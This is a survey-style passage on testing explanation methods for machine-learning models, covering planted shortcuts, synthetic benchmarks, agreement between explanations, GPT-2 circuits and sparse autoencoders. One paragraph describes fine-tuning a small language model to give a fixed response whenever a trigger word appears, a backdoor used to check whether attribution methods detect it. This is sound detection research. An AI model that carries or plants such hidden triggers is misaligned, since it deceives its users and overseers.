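A more demanding test compares the explanation with a known right answer. Suppose a bank takes its old loan files, replaces each decision with the result of a coin toss, and stamps every file now marked "approve". Nothing else in the files predicts the new decisions, so a model that predicts nearly all of them correctly must be using the stamp.

The coin toss is the important step. In an earlier benchmark, Adebayo and others gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and claimed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

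Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random. They then altered every positively labelled image, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy, and a correct map for these networks would put nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, putting 69% of its attribution there on average, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, although its absence was the reason for the other label.

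For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so only the articles predicted the label. They tested attention weights, the numbers some networks use to combine information from different words. Many people read these weights as attributions, but the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. Networks that select some words as a rationale and classify using only those words did much better, and nearly all picked the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, some rationales included useless articles from the other half.

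In all these tests, the researchers knew where the shortcut was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who doesn't know where it is. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and put a hospital tag on the images of one age group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that group, and as normal if it switched less than 10%. The table gives the visual similarity between pairs of maps. By the rule of thumb they used, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

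| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network that uses the tag; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network; the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, network that uses the tag; untagged image, normal network | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can confirm a shortcut someone already suspects. The second row shows false alarms, where the maps resemble the tag even though the network ignores it. The third row covers the engineer who has no tagged images. Guided Backprop produces almost the same maps for the faulty network as for the normal one. The other two methods produce different maps for the two networks, but she is unlikely to have a normal network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. When the shortcut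 was a blurred background, the methods struggled even when the tester knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only people who had been warned about possible shortcuts and used a method that tests for a named concept reliably rejected a faulty classifier. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

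Combining maps from many images may help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark on some of the zebra training photographs. When a quarter of those photographs had the watermark, adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, but the watermark already ranked about second among 12 image parts in the attributions. This is an advantage over checking accuracy, although the watermark was on the list of parts from the start.

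### Data that follow a stated rule

Researchers can also generate all the data themselves. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that inserts a distinctive pattern into a time series and records its position. An explanation should then highlight that part of the series.

The researcher knows the rule behind the labels, but the network may have learned a different one. If high incomes and company pensions always went together in generated loan files, a network might use the pension when the rule uses income, and the test would mark a correct explanation of the network as wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) explains a trained network but takes its right answers from the labelling rule. It scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a network can reach the correct label without using the rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine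 your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that the network uses the shape.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed the assumption by setting a network's weights by hand, so that it computes exactly the function they chose. They compared seven attribution methods on these networks and on ordinary trained ones. The table shows mean squared errors, so zero is perfect. In the cancellation test, some features cancel the effect of others.

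| Method | Weighted sum, hand-built | Interaction, hand-built | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
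| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Every method did well on a weighted sum but got cancellation wrong. The three gradient-based methods did worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in the popular software library Captum. One hand-built network has inputs that can't affect its prediction, yet Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them so much credit that its error was 62.9. The error was zero when the calculation was done as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. On a trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, which would not have raised concern. The design is best at catching faults like this, because the inputs have no effect by construction and the mistake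 must therefore be in the explanation.

The right answer is less certain for trained networks. When Lee and colleagues put shapes on unrelated backgrounds, about 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine distant parts of an image more freely. They think the transformer may really use the background, but the score would look the same if the attribution methods were wrong.

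They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Removing one piece of text at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Sampled Shapley values put 67% on it, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. For a version of the model that obeyed the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes the right answer from the trained model, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned the intended rule. The framework removes part of an input and counts the fall in the model's output as that part's true importance. Its images are silhouettes of artificial birds made of six parts. The training images include birds with parts missing, so that removing a wing doesn't produce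 an image unlike any in the training data. The framework also turns the outlines into time series and generates tables with three features. A score of 1 means that an explanation matches the true importances.

| Data | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE, which masks random stretches) | 0.01 (KernelSHAP) |
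| Tables | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the nine methods they tested is consistently close to the truth, but some of the differences in score come from how the methods define importance. In the tables, a feature's true importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step out of 100. The gradient measures almost exactly that, so its score of 0.98 is unsurprising. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, but it defines importance differently, by comparing the input with a baseline of zero. The loan applicant's Shapley values were also judged by a definition of importance other than their own when the test removed one feature at a time.

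### From known models to unknown ones

A method that credits an input the model can't use has failed under any sensible definition of importance, however common or rare such models are. Success is harder to generalise, because the best method in the 2026 benchmark changed with the type of data, and both hand-built networks and artificial birds are much simpler than the models people want explained.

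Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. This seems worth the effort, since a method that misses a planted watermark in X-rays is unlikely to find an accidental one. But a method that passes may still miss subtler shortcuts. In the bird experiments, SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, which people need less help finding.

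## Comparing explanations across runs, inputs, methods and models

Most models have no planted shortcut or other known correct explanation to check against, so researchers often compare explanations with each other. They can explain one input twice, explain two similar inputs, apply two methods to one model, or apply one method to two models. Papers use "consistency" for agreement in any of these comparisons, but explanations should sometimes differ.

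| What changes | What stays fixed | A measure of agreement | When explanations should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's random draws | model, input, method | share of top features that two runs have in common | always |
| The input, slightly | model, method | change in the explanation per unit of change in the input | where the model treats both inputs the same way |
| The method | model, input | overlap, signs and order of the top features | if both methods answer the same question |
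| The model | input, method | rank correlation of the attributions | if both models use the features in the same way |

### The same input twice

LIME draws a new random set of altered inputs on every run, so its surrogate can change between runs. For example, if it sampled only four loan files, it might draw the applicant's file and the three files that each lack one of her features. The surrogate's weights would then be 0.4 for income, 0.1 for the missed payment and 0.6 for repayment. If it instead drew her file, the empty file, one with only a high income and one with only a missed payment, the weights would be 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. Both surrogates fit their four files perfectly, but the missed payment has a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second. Real runs use far more samples, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

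In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures of this noise. The variables stability index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. The coefficients stability index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for each feature's weight overlap between runs. This second index is rather lenient, since noisy runs have wide intervals, which can overlap even when the weights are far apart. They tested LIME on a credit model built from the records of several Italian lenders, with ten runs and seven features per explanation. Explanations for the same customer were consistent under one choice of settings and totally different under a bad one.

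Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a stable surrogate can still be a poor imitation of the model. Widening the neighbourhood gives LIME more samples, but the surrogate then describes the model less well near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the neighbourhood width that makes the surrogate most stable while still fitting well.

SHAP's explanations can also change between runs when it draws a random sample of records to fill in hidden features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on each input, with 100 background records per run. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature in explanations of the same neural network differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the most common leading feature came first in about 96% of runs. For one rejected borrower, the top three features were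 credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

The choice of measure can hide such changes. When Hwang and colleagues treated the attributions as lists of numbers and measured the distance between them, almost no pair of runs exceeded their benchmark for serious disagreement. When they compared the top three features, up to 49% of pairs did. Features with nearly equal attributions can swap places after a tiny change, and a person who sees only the top three can't tell that the attributions barely changed.

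Replacing the random records with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree, 89% of the top-three lists computed with cluster averages differed by more than the benchmark from those computed with all the training data, compared with 6% for random records. Cluster averages are a different baseline, so the SHAP values were more consistent but measured something different. Averaging several runs with random records seems better, because it reduces the noise without changing the baseline.

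Rule-based explanations vary too. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) shows five different explanations that one method produced for the same input and dataset.

### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability by searching near an input x for the input x′ whose explanation changes most for its distance:

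L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

Here φ is the attribution, and a low L means high stability. For categorical data, the search covers only real cases. No value of L is right for every purpose, so L is used to compare methods.

They found that LIME and SHAP were stable for a simple linear classifier but not for a small neural network. In one test, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look very different. LIME was especially unstable on handwritten digits. Part of its instability may be noise between runs, and a search for the largest difference will tend to pick runs where noise happened to increase the difference. Explaining each input twice would show how much of L comes from noise.

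For the loan applicant, hiding one feature at a time gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. If each changed feature counts as a distance of 1, her nearest neighbours are the three files that lack one of her features:

| File | Score | Attributions (income, missed payment, repayment) | Change from hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the income | 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Without the missed payment | 0.8 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.61 |
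| Without the repayment | 0.3 | 0.2, −0.5, 0 | 0.87 |

L is therefore 0.87. This value comes from the file without the repayment, where the score falls by 0.6 and the missed payment starts to count heavily against the applicant, so an explanation that stayed the same would be false.

An explanation may also have to differ between inputs that get almost the same score. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then levels off. Applicants with incomes of $49,000 and $51,000 get almost the same score, but a small raise would increase the score only for the first. An explanation that reports the model's slope correctly changes from 0.01 for the first applicant to zero for the second. A method that averages the slope over a wide range might report 0.005 for both, which is stable but wrong in each case.

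Proofs also link the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. It proves that SmoothGrad's output can change no faster than the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the spread of the noise. Adding noise therefore strengthens the stability guarantee, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood of the input. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, similarly find that locally smooth models tend to have stable explanations.

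A less stable explanation method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on models simple enough to read directly. LIME appeared to be the least stable but gave the most accurate explanations by two measures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the importance of stability should depend on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, whereas someone using the model to learn about the world may want only the stable influences.

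### Different methods on one model

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features and whether each one's contribution was positive or negative. All but one thought that the importance scores weren't comparable between methods.

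Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each explanation. Feature agreement is the share of these features that both explanations include. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both position and sign. The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

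Hiding one feature at a time ranks repayment as the loan applicant's most important feature, but her Shapley values (0.367, −0.133 and 0.267) rank income first.

| Measure | Top 1 | Top 2 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all three features, the rank correlation is 0.5 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.67. Feature agreement is always 1 when k includes every feature. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, and at that setting even two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

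That experiment explained a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants with six methods. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a news classifier, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP when they scored large regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

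Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 33% of answers, people cited something about the method, such as its theory or how recent it was. In 32%, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity, though fidelity metrics can also conflict.

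Many of these disagreements may not be real conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a check in four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the ways they fill in hidden features.
3. Measure how much error comes from approximation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

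The loan applicant's two explanations fail at the second step, because their baselines differ, so both can be correct.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features and to how methods fill in hidden features, and looks for regions of the input where methods agree. In the loan model, applicants without a missed payment form such a region. Their score is 0.4, or 0.8 with a high income, regardless of repayment, so both methods give income 0.4 and repayment zero. The methods disagree about our applicant because her repayment affects the score only in combination with her missed payment.

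### Different models with the same predictions

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec call explanations consistent if they are similar for different models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* objects that two such models may use different features (the Rashomon effect), in which case their explanations should differ.

Suppose a second bank uses the surrogate 0.3 + 0.35A − 0.15B + 0.25C as its model, so the two banks always make the same decision. Hiding one feature at a time gives our applicant 0.35, −0.15 and 0.25 at the second bank, so income ranks highest there, while repayment ranks highest at the first bank. Each explanation is true of its own bank's score. If the banks explained only the decision to approve or refuse, a method that uses only outputs would have to give the same explanation for both banks.

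*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations, using 24 datasets, four models based on decision trees and one linear model. On inputs where all five models made the same prediction, 35.4% of comparisons between two models' SHAP explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. On census data about income, one of the tree models relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the linear model relied most on education, sex and age, a difference that an auditor checking for use of a person's sex needs to see.

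The type of model may explain less of the gap than it appears to. Thackshanaramana B used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the linear model, and the versions can fill in hidden features differently. With LIME, which treats both types alike, the gap between the averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on five datasets. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the difference between the SHAP versions could also have contributed. In another test, two tree models trained with different random seeds had identical explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations stay the same after retraining, because the software's default settings involve no random sampling and probably produced the same model twice.

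Thackshanaramana B suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of an input, and reporting an explanation with confidence only if the average is above 0.7. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. Like averaging attributions over retrained models, this method is better suited to studying loan default in general than to explaining why one bank refused a loan.

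### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two explanations is evidence that they are correct only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two methods each correctly identify the most important of three features 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random, with equal probability. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both make the same mistake 4.5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. If one method copies the other, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time.

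Related methods tend to agree because they work in similar ways. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, and both methods multiply by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, warns that methods that agree strongly can all be wrong. It treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks, and notes that changing a single method's settings can also cause such disagreement.

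Agreement between explanations is weaker evidence that they are correct when developers aim for it directly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between two explanation methods a goal of training. This could produce a simpler model that both methods describe correctly, but it could also produce one on which they make the same mistake. Even perfect agreement can be uninformative. An edge detector's outlines are identical across runs and models because they don't depend on the classifier.

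### How many cases an explanation covers

An explanation of one decision is more useful if it also applies to other cases. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a decision with a rule, called an anchor, that is nearly sufficient for it. *MAnchors* (2025) defines a rule's precision as how reliably the model gives the same output for inputs that satisfy the rule, and its coverage as how large that group of inputs is. The Anchors method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold, usually 0.95.

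Suppose that 100 people have applied to the first bank. Fifty had only a high income, 20 had none of the features, 10 had only a missed payment, and 10 had all three features. Five had a high income and an unrepaid missed payment, and five had a low income and a repaid one. These rules could explain our applicant's approval:

| Rule | Applicants covered | Of these, approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
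| High income and a repayment | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| High income | 65 | 60 | 92% |
| No condition | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Dropping the repayment from the rule raises its coverage from 10% to 65% but lowers its precision to 92%, below the threshold, so Anchors would keep the repayment. If instead two applicants had a high income and an unrepaid missed payment, and 53 had only a high income, the shorter rule's precision would rise to 97% and Anchors would choose it. The model and our applicant's file are the same in both cases, but the second explanation omits the repayment, even though the bank would have refused her without it.

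Tests on real models show the same trade-off. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared Anchors with its own rules, which have no precision threshold. For one complex type of model, its rules covered more cases than the Anchors rules on every dataset where the comparison was possible. But their precision was between 0.8 and 0.9 on most datasets, while all the Anchors rules exceeded 0.95. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default version of Anchors for text looks for the shortest rule instead of maximising coverage directly, because shorter rules tend to cover more. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presented an early version of the idea behind Anchors, also used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort.

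Another approach is to show a few explanations that together represent the model. SP-LIME, from the paper that introduced LIME, scores each feature by its importance across many explanations. It then repeatedly adds the explanation that brings in the most important features not yet shown. The chosen explanations cover important features but may not cover the different kinds of cases. If we compute attributions by hiding one feature at a time, all three features have non-zero attributions for our applicant, so her explanation alone would give the highest possible coverage score. Yet only 10 of the 100 applicants have a file like hers, and adding explanations for the 50 with only a high income would not raise the score.

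Prototypes and criticisms, which Been Kim and others proposed in 2016, represent cases instead. Prototypes are a few examples whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. At this bank, the file with only a high income could be a prototype, and the file with a high income and an unrepaid missed payment could be a criticism. On their own, these examples describe only the applicants. Adding the model's scores of 0.8 and 0.3 shows that a high income isn't always enough, but not whether repaying the missed payment would help.

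### Explanations that survive retraining

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How good is your explanation?*, measure representativeness differently, by testing whether an explanation depends on the network having seen the image being explained in training. They split the training images into five parts and train five networks, each without one part. For each image, they compare the explanation from the network that never saw it with the explanations from the other four.

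MeGe, a score for generalisability, is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average distance between two networks' explanations of the same image when both classify it correctly. ReCo, a score for relative consistency, assumes that the explanations should differ more when one network is right and the other wrong than when both are right. It measures how well a distance threshold separates these two groups of comparisons, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation.

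Fel and colleagues damaged some networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell, while a fidelity measure hardly changed. That is what one should expect, since an accurate explanation of a bad network is still accurate. They also compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. On small photographs, the results were:

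| Method | MeGe, ordinary | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ordinary | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| GradCAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

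A low score may come from the method or from real differences in how the networks work. A high MeGe can also mislead. Fel and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by the image, which can make two maps look alike whatever the networks do. But both scores rose for six of the seven methods when the type of network changed, so much of the inconsistency probably came from the ordinary networks rather than the methods.

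## Tests of explanations of a network's internal workings

A mechanistic explanation describes how particular parts of a network compute its output. Researchers test it by switching parts off, or by giving a part the activity it would have had on another input, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Tests that only change the input can't distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs by different steps. Many mechanistic explanations describe a circuit, a set of parts and connections that performs one task. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the parts are often attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another's.

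### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for evaluating a circuit. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average performance when everything outside C is turned off. The sign \ means "without".

1. Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the network.
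2. Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, so the two still match after the same damage.
3. Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K of its other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so v matters in at least one situation.

Suppose the bank replaces its table with a network, and consider five of its parts. The main path carries the applicant's repayment to the output through parts a₁ and a₂. If that path fails, a backup path through b₁ and b₂ does the same. The fifth part, e, does nothing. The applicant scores 0.9 if either path is intact and 0.3 if neither is.

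| Proposed circuit | F(C) | Largest incompleteness | Parts that fail minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0.9 | 0.6 | none |
| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 0.9 | 0 | none |
| all five parts | 0.9 | 0 | e |

A circuit containing only the main path is perfectly faithful. But switching off a₁ lowers the circuit's score to 0.3 while the network's stays at 0.9, so the circuit is incomplete. A developer relying on this circuit to make the network ignore repayments might disable a₁ and find that nothing had changed.

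The minimality test uses the set K for a similar reason. In the circuit with both paths, switching off a₁ alone has no effect, which would make a₁ look useless, but switching it off when b₁ is already off lowers the score by 0.6.

### A circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, the model's raw score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name by 3.56.

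The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To switch a head off, they replaced its activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. With every head outside the circuit switched off, the gap was 87% of its full size.

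GPT-2 has a backup path like the one in the bank's network. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the main name-copying heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A cruder circuit without them scored about as well on faithfulness, so testing faithfulness alone could not have revealed that anything was missing.

The larger circuit was still incomplete. Incompleteness scores were low when K was chosen at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging K found scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the full gap. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed little more than 1% of the gap.

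The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding one raised the share of sentences in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

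### Choosing how to switch parts off

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two switched parts off in the same way. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit. When they switched off individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the original 87% describes average behaviour and may not hold for a particular sentence.

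Some of these procedures test the circuit on different tasks. Setting a head's activity to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the activity with an average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name. Under the first procedure, the circuit therefore has to predict that a name comes next as well as which name. The choice between them needs a reason, as does the choice of baseline for an attribution.

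Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of test can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They used tiny transformers compiled from written programs instead of trained, so that the right circuit is known. One of these transformers outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count if the test instead replaces its activity with activity from another input, because that changes nothing. An earlier study had given three circuit-finding algorithms lower scores because its reference circuit assumed zeroing while the algorithms used replacement. When the reference circuit also assumed replacement, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

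Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make comparisons fairer by fixing the replacement inputs for four tasks and five models. Their faithfulness score is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m measures performance and ∅ is the network with every part off. In the bank's network, the main path gets (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 1, and a₁ alone gets 0. A circuit-finding method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One overall score is the area under f across these sizes, and another is the area between f and 1. They can disagree, because leaving out heads that work against the right answer can push f above 1. That improves the first score but worsens the second, which rewards matching the model and not beating it.

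Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit for the name task, so they could check directly which connections each method found. Across the benchmark, the best methods either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions were particularly effective.

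A circuit that works on one kind of sentence may fail on another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit limited to 5% of the model's connections was found using two-person sentences. Its faithfulness was only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with a third person.

### Sparse autoencoders

Circuits built from heads or single neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In the version that *Position* (2025) describes, an encoder turns the network's activity x into a list of features z, which can be longer than x but has only a few non-zero entries. A decoder then rebuilds the activity as x̂. Training minimises

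‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. People then interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, or by changing it and watching the output.

Because counting active features favours ever larger dictionaries, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. With L active features out of D, and B bits for each feature's strength, a description takes at most about

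L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. Identifying those features and giving their values at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits per word or word fragment, compared with 5,376 for listing the network's 768 activity values directly. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 fragments needs only one active feature but takes about 2,006 bits by the formula. The paper gives 13,993, which doesn't match the formula, but the autoencoder has the shortest description either way. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variation.

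Bits also help decide when to split a feature. Suppose 10% of texts are French and 10% are legal. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property, or three features, for French legal texts, other French texts and other legal texts. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the bits from how often each feature is active:

| Texts that are both French and legal | Active features, two or three in the dictionary | Bits, two or three in the dictionary |
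|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.94 or 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 or 0.12 | 0.94 or 0.69 |

Counting active features always favours the split, while description length favours it only when the two properties often occur together. This seems right, since a frequent combination should have its own feature. On handwritten digits, with reconstruction error held equal, autoencoders whose features looked like pen strokes gave the shortest descriptions. The features of sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits, and those of denser ones resembled small fragments.

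A short description and a good reconstruction don't show that the network uses the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting, so recovery was possible. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used larger and more realistic artificial data and found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true ones.

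Results on real language models are also discouraging. In the 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating a concept that a model used in a task. A method given the concept in advance did best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets out a way to test the benchmarks themselves, using 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. A benchmark is useful for ranking the trained autoencoders only if its scores distinguish the perfect one from the damaged ones.

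### Rival explanations and compact proofs

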